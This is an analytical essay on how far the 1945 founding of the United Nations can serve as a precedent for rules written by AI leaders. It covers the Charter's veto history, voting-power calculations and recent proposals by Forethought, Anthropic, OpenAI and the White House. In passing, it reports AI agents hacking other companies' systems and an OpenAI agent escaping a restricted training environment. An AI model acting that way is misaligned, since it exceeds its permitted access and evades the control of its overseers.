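# Limits of the 1945 United Nations founding as a precedent for an order founded by AI leaders

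## The founding of the United Nations and what an AI-led founding would be

The countries at war with Germany, Italy and Japan founded the United Nations (UN), an organization of states, in 1945 to keep the peace after the Second World War. A few great powers wrote most of its founding treaty, the Charter. Five states took permanent seats on its strongest body, each with a veto, and dozens of others joined without these privileges. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the UN's founding as a precedent for what might happen if a state, a coalition or a company pulls far ahead in AI and starts writing rules for everyone else.

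### From a wartime alliance to a charter

The name "United Nations" predates the organization. On 1 January 1942, twenty-six governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, pledging their full resources to the war and promising not to make a separate peace. The declaration did not provide for a postwar organization. Twenty-one more states joined it over the next three years. *Origin and Evolution*, the opening chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, reprints the declaration in full.

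According to *Preparatory Years*, a short official history by the United Nations, the Moscow Declaration of 30 October 1943 was the first official document to expressly mention a body like the United Nations. In it, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China recognized the need for a general international organization, based on the "sovereign equality" of peace-loving states and open to large and small ones. Each of the four then had its own experts work on a draft.

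Their delegates compared results at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, between 21 August and 7 October 1944. The Americans and the British negotiated first with the Soviet delegation and then with the Chinese. The resulting proposals already had most of the later Charter in them: an assembly of all members, a court, a secretariat, and a council of eleven with permanent seats for the four powers and, "in due course", France. But they contained no voting rules for the council, only a note that the question was still under consideration.

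Although many states attended the founding conference, Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude in *Research note on the UN Charter* that the United States and Britain did most of the drafting. They add that Britain sometimes let the United States take the credit to keep American opinion friendly to the plan. The note is based on about twenty hours of research, mainly in two histories, so its more detailed judgements should be treated with some caution. The documents are consistent with its broader point that the Charter's main outlines were settled before most states had a say.

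Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin filled the gap in the voting rules at Yalta in February 1945. The difficult case was a great power that was itself a party to a dispute. *The Making of the United Nations* describes their formula as an American compromise that the Soviet side had rejected at Dumbarton Oaks. Under it, a permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, so it cannot block the recommendation by itself. It can still vote on, and veto, sanctions or the use of force. Time's contemporary article *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future* reported that Stalin had conceded nothing on the veto over action. The British and Americans also promised to support separate membership for two Soviet republics, Ukraine and White Russia (now Belarus), according to the protocol reproduced in The National Archives' *Yalta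 Conference*.

Invitations to the founding conference went out on 5 March 1945. To qualify, a state had to have signed the 1942 Declaration and declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March. Eleven states, including Turkey, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, signed between 7 February and 1 March, most of them probably because of the deadline. France agreed to attend but declined to be a sponsor.

The conference opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after Roosevelt's death, and ended on 26 June. The United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference* recounts that the fifty participating states worked from the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, the Yalta agreement and amendments put forward by various governments. Each delegation had one vote, and every part of the Charter needed a two-thirds majority. A New Zealand amendment to make all members resist aggression against any one of them drew considerable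 support but fell short of that majority. The delegates adopted the whole text unanimously on 25 June and signed it the next day. Poland, which had no generally recognized government during the conference, signed in October as the fifty-first original member.

After signing the Charter, governments still had to ratify it. It could take effect only when all five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had done so, which happened on 24 October 1945. By then, the United States had tested an atomic bomb and dropped two on Japan.

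### Who decides what under the Charter

Article 2 of the United Nations Charter commits the organization to "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The General Assembly comes closest to that principle, since every member has a seat and one vote. Important questions need two thirds of the members present and voting. On most matters, including war and peace, the Assembly can only make recommendations, and it may not make them on a dispute that the Security Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. The main exception is the budget, which the Assembly approves and whose cost it divides among the members. A member that falls two full years behind with its contributions normally loses its vote.

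The Security Council can give orders. Under Article 25, the members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Those decisions can go as far as trade embargoes and military force. A state without a seat on the Council can therefore be bound by a vote it had no part in.

Article 23 still lists the five permanent members by their 1945 names, including the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics. The People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat after the Soviet Union collapsed, both without an amendment.

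At first the Council had eleven seats, six of them held by elected members serving two-year terms. Procedural decisions needed seven votes from any members. All other decisions needed seven votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase creates the veto, although the Charter never uses the word. The Council has loosened the rule slightly in practice by not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto.

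The voting rules gave the elected members some power. Even when the five permanent members agreed, they needed two more votes, so any five of the six elected members could block a proposal by withholding theirs, though a single permanent member could do so alone. Since 1965 the Council has had fifteen seats and required nine votes, so the permanent members now need four more votes, and it takes seven of the ten elected members to block them.

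The veto also applies to more than questions of war. The Assembly admits or expels members and appoints the Secretary-General, the organization's chief official, only on the Council's recommendation. The UN therefore cannot expel a permanent member that votes against its own expulsion.

Article 108 makes the arrangement very hard to undo. An amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the Assembly's members, and then ratification by two thirds of all members, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Article 109 allows a general conference to review the Charter, but its recommendations need the same ratification. Each of the five permanent members can therefore keep its veto for as long as it likes. The Dumbarton Oaks draft already required the assent of every permanent member, so this was part of the great powers' plan well before the San Francisco conference.

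According to the legal library of the United Nations, members have amended the Charter only three times, all in the 1960s and 1970s. The amendments changed the size of the Security Council and of the Economic and Social Council, and the number of votes that certain decisions require, but none removed any member's veto. The General Assembly approved the Security Council's enlargement from eleven seats to fifteen in 1963, by 96 votes to 11 with 4 abstentions, and the change took effect in August 1965.

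### What it means to be ahead in AI

An AI leader is a state, coalition or company that is ahead in advanced AI. The value of that lead depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ on which people it must match. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold at roughly the median human, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) sets it at the most competent humans on most tasks. Some other definitions are based on economic effects instead of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to these differences in definition. Two governments that both expect AGI within five years could therefore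 be preparing for rather different things.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires an intellect to greatly surpass humans in virtually every domain of interest, so a program that is better than any human only at chess does not qualify.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, which then do more of that work and do it better, and the loop continues. This could make a short lead matter more. A six-month lead is small when systems take years to change much, but it could separate systems that are hardly comparable if a new generation arrives every few weeks.

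A decisive strategic advantage is a lead, in technology and other means, large enough to dominate all other actors combined. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches how an intelligence explosion might produce one. The first project to reach superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The note presents this scenario as speculative, with the outcome depending on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts, and how far the project can get without outside suppliers and partners.

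*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a leader would get that far. The case for racing seems to assume that at some level of capability, AI gives its owner command over everyone with weaker AI, even those just one level below. A capable rival might also close the gap by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. States that fear subjection could resort to sabotage or military attack, and the paper expects them to consider both. The outcome depends largely on how well a leader can protect its models and data centres while it is still vulnerable, which is uncertain because no intelligence explosion has happened yet. An AI leader may also be ahead without having a decisive strategic advantage, and still depend on others for chips, markets or its own safety.

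### Who could lead a founding

In an AI-led founding, one or more AI leaders would do most of the work of setting up lasting international rules and offices. A leader that got its way by threats, without setting up standing rules, would not meet this definition. A global AGI project under the UN, which Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists among the alternatives to a coalition of democracies, would not meet it either if the UN's existing members set the project's terms.

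One state might act as founder. A Forethought proposal, which uses the UN's formation as an analogy, has the United States pause its most advanced AI development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

A coalition of states could do it instead, and its membership would matter a good deal. *An international project to develop AGI* describes a coalition of democracies, including the United States, that would build AGI jointly. These states would mostly be on friendly terms already. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back the development of superintelligence by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting dangerous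 research. Their plan is designed for members that distrust each other, so verification is a central part of the agreement.

Companies are the least familiar candidates. A company might well be the first to build AGI, but Forethought thinks it less likely than a government project to end up ruling, because its home government has far more force, can monitor it, and can take it over. Companies also differ formally from the founders of 1945. The Charter admits only states, and a company has no parliament to ratify a treaty and no vote in the General Assembly. A founding by companies would need some other form, or a government to act for them.

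### Four conditions of 1945

Four conditions that helped the 1945 settlement work may or may not hold for an AI-led founding. There were several founding powers, and each could block the others. Their privileges were tied to a war that they and the other members had fought on the same side. Smaller states could withhold something the founders wanted. The order relied on the consent of states, which bound themselves by signing and ratifying the Charter.

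## What the 1945 precedent is used to argue

Forethought compares the UN's founding with a possible founding for AI in two working notes. One proposes that the United States host a convention during a month-long pause in its frontier AI development. In the other, van der Merwe and Hadshar look to the origins of the UN Charter for lessons about future agreements on AGI. Neither note is finished research, and the convention proposal's author did not plan to continue that line of inquiry.

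### A convention during a one-month pause

The United States would commit in advance to the pause, which would begin once AI crossed a certain threshold. A panel of leading experts would decide when that had happened, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. Forethought wants the pause to begin late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion approaching and can use AI to help them deliberate, but before any one country has far more power than all the others. Other states could then still credibly threaten to steal model weights, withhold essential equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons.

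Delegates would spend the month drafting treaties on issues such as limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and ways to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Countries that sent delegates would have to pause their own AI development and refrain from aggression such as stealing model weights.

Forethought compares this entry condition with the UN's. In 1945, it says, membership was partly a reward for joining the Allies, while the United States still wrote almost all of the Charter. Similarly, a country that paused would get a seat at the convention and a chance to be heard, but not an equal say. Forethought is open to giving other countries more power, but thinks that would be much harder to achieve politically.

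A pause is an odd condition for joining, though, because a country without frontier AI would give up nothing, while a close competitor such as China, whose pause would matter most, would give up a great deal.

Forethought calls the UN a "near miss" for meaningful global governance and concedes that both it and the League of Nations have been fairly toothless. It argues that conditions are better now because the Western powers are closely allied, stronger together than any rival, and less distrustful of China than they were of the Soviet Union after 1945. It adds that narrower treaties, such as those on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, the ozone layer and world trade, have done better than the UN. Both arguments are reasonable, but they make 1945 less important to the case, because the first rests on how much the world has changed since then and the second relies on different precedents.

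A further objection is that a country in the lead could gain far more by pressing ahead than by pausing. Forethought answers that a convention would lower the risk of theft, broken supply chains and pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders may be uneasy about an upheaval that could unseat them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but days later President Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to cooperate much because the United States was leading: "Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). His remark is not a settled policy, but it is consistent with the objection.

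The plan also requires the leader to be more than a month ahead and the intelligence explosion to take months or a few years, not days. Forethought thinks both are likely. It also discusses the commitment problem of whether the treaties would have any force once the United States had become overwhelmingly powerful.

### What was inevitable in 1945 and what was not

Van der Merwe and Hadshar consider some kind of great-power veto nearly inevitable. During the Charter negotiations, the sponsoring powers could already in effect block other countries' amendments, even though each delegation formally had one vote. Congress insisted on a veto for the United States, which meant the Soviet Union would have to get one too. Planners also expected the UN to have a serious military force, which probably made the great powers more eager to control its use.

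Van der Merwe and Hadshar add that Congress had rejected the League of Nations because it lacked a veto. This is doubtful, because the League's council generally needed unanimity, and they explain elsewhere that Republicans objected to a loss of sovereignty and to foreign entanglements. Their broader point about domestic politics still holds. Roosevelt and Truman remembered that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League, and both gave senior Republicans major roles in the negotiations.

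France's permanent seat, by contrast, was far from inevitable. Churchill was largely responsible for it, apparently because he wanted a second European power to balance American influence within the Western bloc, and France had to be persuaded to accept. If this is right, 1945 is a better guide to whether founders will claim privileges than to which states will be founders.

The reach of the veto was perhaps contingent as well. The Charter exempts procedural matters, but the members had to work out in practice what counted as procedural. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that within a couple of years both the United States and the Soviet Union were using the veto on matters other than war and peace. They are wrong about the United States, which cast its first veto only in 1970. In the early years it usually had enough allies on the Council to defeat a proposal without a veto. They warn that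 their note had not been reviewed by an expert in the field, who would probably have caught this error.

The two Forethought notes also differ on who wrote the Charter. The convention proposal gives the United States nearly all the credit. Van der Merwe and Hadshar trace that view to American sources. Their evidence that Britain shared the work comes from Andrew Ehrhardt's 2020 study of the British Foreign Office.

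The American contribution was still very large. A State Department subcommittee met 45 times in nine months and sent Roosevelt a preliminary draft in March 1943. By the end of that year, the American draft included the main bodies of the later Charter and a veto for four powers. Cordell Hull, then Secretary of State, later recalled that all its essential points had survived the talks at Dumbarton Oaks.

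So "almost wholly" is somewhat exaggerated. This matters mainly because it makes 1945 look like a founding by one state. Even where the Americans wrote the text, they needed terms that the Soviet Union would sign and the Senate would ratify. An AI leader that needed nobody's agreement would be in a different position, even if it produced a very similar document.

### A forecast, a design lesson and a justification

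At least three conclusions might follow from the 1945 founding, and they need different kinds of support. The first is a forecast that whoever leads in AI will write the rules. The second is a design lesson that founders should accept some inequality, granting privileges to important parties so that they join. The third is a justification, that an unequal founding can become legitimate.

The forecast has the most historical support. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, followed Hiroshima and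 Nagasaki. He allows that states sometimes act quickly without a catastrophe on that scale, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

Rule-writing on AI is already very unequal. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only the seven wealthy states of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. He also notes that states control markets and strategic inputs such as chips, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. A forecast that "the leader" will write the rules therefore doesn't specify whether that means a government, a company, or both bargaining with each other.

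The threshold in Forethought's convention is meant to turn gradual progress into a single event, so that politicians act before a disaster. If Chesterman is right about crises, this would be difficult, because an announcement by a panel of experts would have to prompt politicians to act, as a world war did in 1945. The forecast could also fail because the leader sees no need for rules, or helps write them and then stays out, as the United States did with the League of Nations.

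The design lesson comes from comparing the League with the UN. On the standard account, which van der Merwe and Hadshar summarize, the League failed partly because it lacked support from the great powers, and the UN's planners were more pragmatic. The veto was needed to get the United States and the Soviet Union into the same organization, while smaller states got seats, votes in the General Assembly and the hope of protection. An AI leader would have a reason to make a similar trade only if it wanted something from the others. In Forethought's plan, the leader wants them to pause and not to attack.

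Forethought defends American control of the convention as politically feasible, not as fair. But 1945 is a tempting example for anyone who wants to justify an unequal founding by AI leaders. They might argue as follows.

1. Most states accepted the Charter by signing and ratifying it, although it gave five of them lasting privileges.
2. Their acceptance was more than submission, because the founders wanted things that smaller states could withhold.
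3. They had a reason to accept the privileges, because the five had fought on their side in the war that led to the organization.
4. None of the five could use the organization to rule everyone else, because the others could block it.
5. An unequal order founded in this way can be legitimate, meaning that it has a right to make decisions that others ought to respect.
6. A founding led by AI leaders could meet the same conditions.
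7. Therefore, a founding led by AI leaders could be legitimate despite being unequal.

Premise 1 depends on state consent, premise 2 on smaller states having leverage, premise 3 on the shared war, and premise 4 on having several founders who can block one another. Premise 6 would be true only if all four conditions, or close substitutes, held again.

Premise 5 is a moral claim, so no fact about 1945 can establish it. Someone could accept everything else on the list and still reject it, for example because millions of people in colonies had no say in accepting the Charter. Widespread acceptance shows that governments were willing to live with an order, but showing that the order had a right to rule requires a further argument.

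If one of the premises fails, an AI-led founding could still be legitimate, but its defenders could no longer rely on the 1945 precedent. They would need another argument, perhaps that the rules were the only way to avert a catastrophe.

### When a historical analogy supports a conclusion

The philosopher Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), sets two main requirements for a good argument from analogy, however many similarities the two cases share. In the familiar case, the shared features must be connected to the outcome that someone wants to infer in the new case. The new case must also have no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding.

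Forethought's convention would resemble the San Francisco conference in having an American host, delegates from many countries, a draft to argue over and a great danger in the background. These similarities are evidence that other states would accept the result only if they help explain why states accepted the Charter. If states accepted it partly because the founders needed their cooperation, an AI leader's ability to do without that cooperation would be a critical difference.

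Politicians are often less careful with historical analogies. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He found that analogies helped them define the problem, judge the stakes, choose a response, and assess whether that response would work, whether it was right and how dangerous it was. Officials tended to pick analogies for their surface similarities and then hold on to them. They often chose the Korean War. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that in Korea, unlike in Vietnam, the United States had a UN mandate and a stable local government to support, but other officials kept using the analogy.

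The 1945 precedent could be misused in the same way, because readers can treat one familiar story as the answer to several questions. A reader who finds it plausible that AI leaders will write the rules may then assume that the rules would be acceptable. Maas calls comparisons of this sort "shallow analogies", a phrase Chesterman quotes.

### Rules that AI leaders propose now

Some AI company leaders, and the government of the country where their companies are based, are already proposing or signing rules. These rules can be compared with the UN Charter even if no one involved had 1945 in mind.

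Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He believes a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression.

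Like-minded democracies would write the first standards. Other countries could join later if they met those standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so national governments would enforce the standards at home. He wants the American government, for instance, to be able to block a model that independent testers find too dangerous. The coalition would deny chips and equipment to adversaries and try to make staying outside less and less attractive.

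Amodei's proposed coalition is close to the design lesson from 1945, but it changes when less friendly states join. The Soviet Union took part in the negotiations before the Charter's text was final. Amodei's coalition would settle its standards among friendly states and admit less friendly ones afterwards, so the founders would be the states least likely to block one another.

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that AI's dangers would not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI threatens people whatever side their government is on. Verification has to reach wherever the risks are, including outside the coalition, and a closed group cannot easily provide that. It also cannot easily claim legitimacy, which in Ryan's view requires that those expected to follow the rules have had some part in shaping them. He notes that developing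 countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits. He would start a process in the UN General Assembly and give a broader body the power to certify or restrict the most dangerous systems.

Ryan points to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as an institution designed for rivals as well as friends. The treaty is a good example of broad membership but hardly of equality, since it recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. Ryan also considers the counter-argument that verification can be very hard to agree on. In 2001, after a decade of work, the United States rejected a draft system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan concludes that work on AI verification should begin early. Amodei could instead conclude that if agreement among rivals takes a decade or more, democracies should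 start with each other.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a narrower membership. Trump signed it with senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He called it "almost like a constitution, in a way", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would write the more detailed rules themselves. The published accounts mention no procedure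 for other companies or governments to join.

The accord creates no legal duties, whereas Security Council decisions bind every UN member. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as Rugaber and colleagues report, suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. The text does not rule out later laws. The accord came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. Those incidents evidently created enough pressure for a signing ceremony but not for binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei himself called the accord only "a start".

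The signatories also have an interest in how strict the rules are. Karpf (2026) raised this problem two weeks earlier in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, after Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow AI development. Karpf agreed that the commercial race was dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning. The permanent members had a similar interest in the rules they wrote in 1945, but they were governments, whereas a company has no authority to consent on behalf of citizens.

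OpenAI made its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and tying the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

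The AI companies would agree on these limits among themselves, and OpenAI wants every frontier company to take part. It also says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. It does not say which body would make that decision, where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI wants shared limits because it believes a cautious company otherwise falls behind. When one of its agents escaped from a restricted training environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says this pause hurt its competitive position. The risk of falling behind gives the companies some leverage over one another, because each has more reason to hold back if the others do too, but it gives countries without a frontier company no comparable leverage.

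OpenAI looks to governments for international rules. In September it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which has a section headed "The United States should lead". Altman argued for shared standards before the UN Security Council the same month.

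## Five founders who could block one another

Each of the five permanent members could block the others, first by refusing to ratify the Charter and later by using its veto. Both methods worked only within the organization. The other founders' votes could not stop a founder from acting alone, though it still had to consider their armies, money and goodwill.

The League of Nations had given many more countries a veto. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly under the unanimity rule. After invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan could block a resolution condemning it. The UN's planners wanted fewer vetoes, but Stalin insisted on a broad one for the Soviet Union, recalling that the League had expelled it for attacking Finland.

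James argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different. He is clearly right about the scope, since three weeks before the signing the great powers were still arguing over whether one of them could stop the Council from even discussing a dispute.

### The quarrel over discussion

The formula agreed at Yalta exempted procedural matters from the veto but left open whether a decision to discuss a dispute was procedural. On 17 May 1945 New Zealand asked the four sponsoring powers exactly which decisions a veto could stop. Only Britain answered. Alexander Cadogan, a senior Foreign Office official, gave his personal opinion that a veto could not block an inquiry into a dispute. Forde and Evatt, the two ministers leading the Australian delegation, described the exchange to Australia's acting prime minister in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945).

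On 1 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, brought Moscow's answer that a permanent member could veto the discussion of any dispute to which it was not a party. Edward Stettinius, the American Secretary of State, replied the next day that the United States could not sign such a Charter, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg added that it would definitely not get through the Senate. Lord Halifax rejected the Soviet position for Britain. China and France also leaned against it, though more mildly. In a second cable, Forde and Evatt noted that Moscow's reading was exactly what Evatt had told the committee the Yalta formula strictly meant.

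Halifax saw three ways forward. The powers could refuse to go on until they agreed, which might mean no organization. They could propose an amendment protecting discussion, which would pass in committee but might leave an organization without the Soviet Union. Or the conference could approve the Charter, and perhaps sign it, on condition that it would not take effect until the powers had settled the question. Halifax had the votes for the amendment, but a majority was of little use against the Soviet Union, whose membership the others needed. He recommended conditional approval.

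Stettinius and his adviser Leo Pasvolsky spent an hour with Gromyko on 4 June discussing whether a great power could veto discussion of a situation. *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records the arguments. Gromyko argued that discussion could start a chain of events that ended in war, so the great powers had to be unanimous from the start. He promised that they would rarely use such a veto. Pasvolsky asked how a member could refuse to discuss a situation before it knew what the situation was. He would allow a veto once the Council had to decide whether to investigate, or whether to break off a discussion that was making matters worse. One of Gromyko's colleagues pointed out that, oddly, a single power could then prevent the Council from ending a discussion but not from starting one.

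Stettinius remarked that the difference seemed such a little thing. Gromyko asked why, in that case, the Americans did not accept the Soviet interpretation.

By then Truman had sent Harry Hopkins, formerly one of Roosevelt's closest advisers, to Moscow to repair relations. Hopkins first talked with Stalin on 26 May, several days before the Soviet answer reached San Francisco, and the veto was not among the subjects Bohlen (1945) listed for that talk in *Memorandum by the Assistant to the Secretary of State (Bohlen)*. Stettinius now asked Hopkins and the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, to raise the veto. In a message forwarded by Grew (1945), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, he referred them to a statement he had made at Yalta on Roosevelt's behalf. Two of its paragraphs stressed full discussion, so that every country could have a fair hearing.

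Hopkins took up the veto in his last talk with Stalin, on 6 June. Harriman (1945), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the President*, told Truman that Stalin "had not understood at all the issues between us". Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, defended the Soviet position, but Stalin overruled him and accepted the American one. Stalin added that he did not consider a country virtuous because it was small. According to *Time*, when a reporter asked Truman whether Hopkins's visit had solved the veto question, he said it certainly had.

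It is less clear why Stalin gave way. Harriman suspected Molotov of misreporting to Stalin, so part of the crisis may have been a misunderstanding. But Stalin also had reasons to settle. The Americans had said they would not sign, and Harriman believed Stalin needed American and British help to get a stable government in Poland. Stalin gave up little, because the sponsors' joint statement on voting still applied Gromyko's chain-of-events argument to nearly everything after the first discussion, including investigations, which Cadogan had wanted to exempt.

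The State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that on 8 June Stettinius urged his colleagues to play down the Soviet "diplomatic defeat". Senator Tom Connally thought that neither side had won decisively. He said he would tell the smaller states, which still had to accept the great powers' interpretation, that the United States considered the Charter's wording on this point essential if it was to join. The Americans had just made the same threat to the Soviet Union.

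The concession held once the Council began work. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting up to 1954, found that members treated putting an item on the agenda as procedural without objection, even when a permanent member voted against it. In July 1946 the Council voted nine to one, with one abstention, to invite Canada to join a debate on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union cast the vote against. But the sponsors had kept a loophole that let a permanent member veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural if members disagreed about it.

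### Equal vetoes and unequal powers

The five states had identical vetoes in law but were otherwise very unequal. The figures below are from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is in billions of international dollars at 1990 prices. Harrison treats his GDP comparisons as indicative, not precise.

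| | GDP in 1938 | GDP in 1945 | Armed forces in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 800 | 1,474 | 11.4 million |
| Soviet Union | 359 | 343 | 12.1 million |
| Britain | 284 | 331 | 5.1 million |
| France | 186 | 101 | no figure |
| China | 321 (without Manchuria) | no figure | no figure |

In 1945 the American economy was more than four times the size of the Soviet one, and nearly twice as large as the Soviet, British and French economies combined. But the Soviet Union had slightly more people under arms than the United States. From 1942 to 1944 it built about 78,000 tanks and self-propelled guns, compared with 86,000 American ones, but only 55 major naval vessels, compared with 6,755. Its army could hold the territory it occupied in eastern Europe, but the country could do very little to the American mainland.

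The other three were much weaker. China's economy had disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937, and Harrison calls China an ally of doubtful military value, partly because of its civil war. France's output was little more than half its prewar level. Britain had five million people in uniform but was close to bankruptcy. American wartime aid ended in August 1945, and by December Britain had negotiated a $3.75 billion loan from the United States.

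Weak founders were less free to use their power to block. According to a State Department record, T. V. Soong, China's foreign minister, said that a strong relationship with the United States was his country's only hope of staying out of the Soviet orbit. He assured the Americans that they could depend on China if the Soviet Union refused to sign. China could legally have blocked the Charter by itself, but its outside option (what it would get if it refused the deal) was terrible, and France's was not much better.

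In 1945, only two powers, or three with Britain, could really check one another. In June the negotiators worried that Moscow or the American Senate would refuse. Nobody seems to have feared that China or France would wreck the conference over the veto. This makes the precedent easier to match than "five founders" suggests, since an AI-led founding would need at least two leaders able to refuse a bad bargain and live with the result, rather than five equal ones.

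The powers could also check one another mainly because each wanted something from the others. James points out that diplomats weighed the veto against Poland, the admission of Argentina, the future of colonies and other disputes, so perhaps no participant wanted the whole package that resulted. A state that gave way on one point could expect something on another, which is hard to arrange when one party needs nothing. The American atomic monopoly began only after the signing in June, so the bomb had no part in the bargain as a proven weapon.

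### One veto or five

A voting index makes it possible to compare a council of several privileged members with a council of one. Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed one in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* to uncover biases that the designers of a voting system might not have intended. In their model, council members join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support first gives the proposal enough votes to pass. A member's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

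In the original Security Council, a proposal needed seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022* quotes the historian Ruth Russell on how the sponsors compromised on seven. Britain and China had wanted a two-thirds majority, while the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a simple majority. Britain objected that with a simple majority, the permanent members would need only one more vote.

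Under the seven-vote rule, an elected member is pivotal only if it comes seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one other elected member. There are five candidates for that one place. The six members before the pivotal one can come in 6! orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 720), and the four after it in 4!, or 24. All eleven can come in 11! orders. The index of an elected member is therefore

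5 × 6! × 4! / 11! = 1/462, or about 0.22%.

The six elected members together have about 1.3% of the voting power, and the permanent members share the other 98.7%, or 19.7% each. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* gives the same figures and also examines the enlargement of 1965. The enlargement slightly raised the elected members' combined share, but ten members now split it instead of six, so each had less than before. A permanent member's power index rose from about 91 times that of an elected member to about 105 times.

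Now suppose that only one of the eleven members has a veto and that a proposal still needs seven votes. The veto holder is pivotal whenever at least six others have joined before it, which happens in five of the eleven places it can take, from seventh to last. Its index is therefore 5/11, or about 45%. The other ten members share 6/11, or about 5.5% each. With two veto holders, the ordinary members' combined share falls to 27%, and with three to 12%.

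Ordinary members score far higher on the index under one privileged founder than under five because the index measures power to make the council act. With five veto holders, a proposal that already has seven supporters usually still needs the vote of one of the five, so an ordinary vote rarely decides anything. With a single veto holder, the missing votes are more often those of ordinary members. Their higher score does not by itself show that an order founded by a single AI leader would be more equal.

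The index leaves out what members can do when the council does not act. If the single veto holder can get what it wants without the council, the ordinary members can do little more than withhold the council's approval. Their combined 55% applies only to council decisions, which the veto holder may not need. In 1945, five founders held 98.7% between them, but they had to agree with one another to use it, and at least one of the others had the means to resist if the strongest acted alone.

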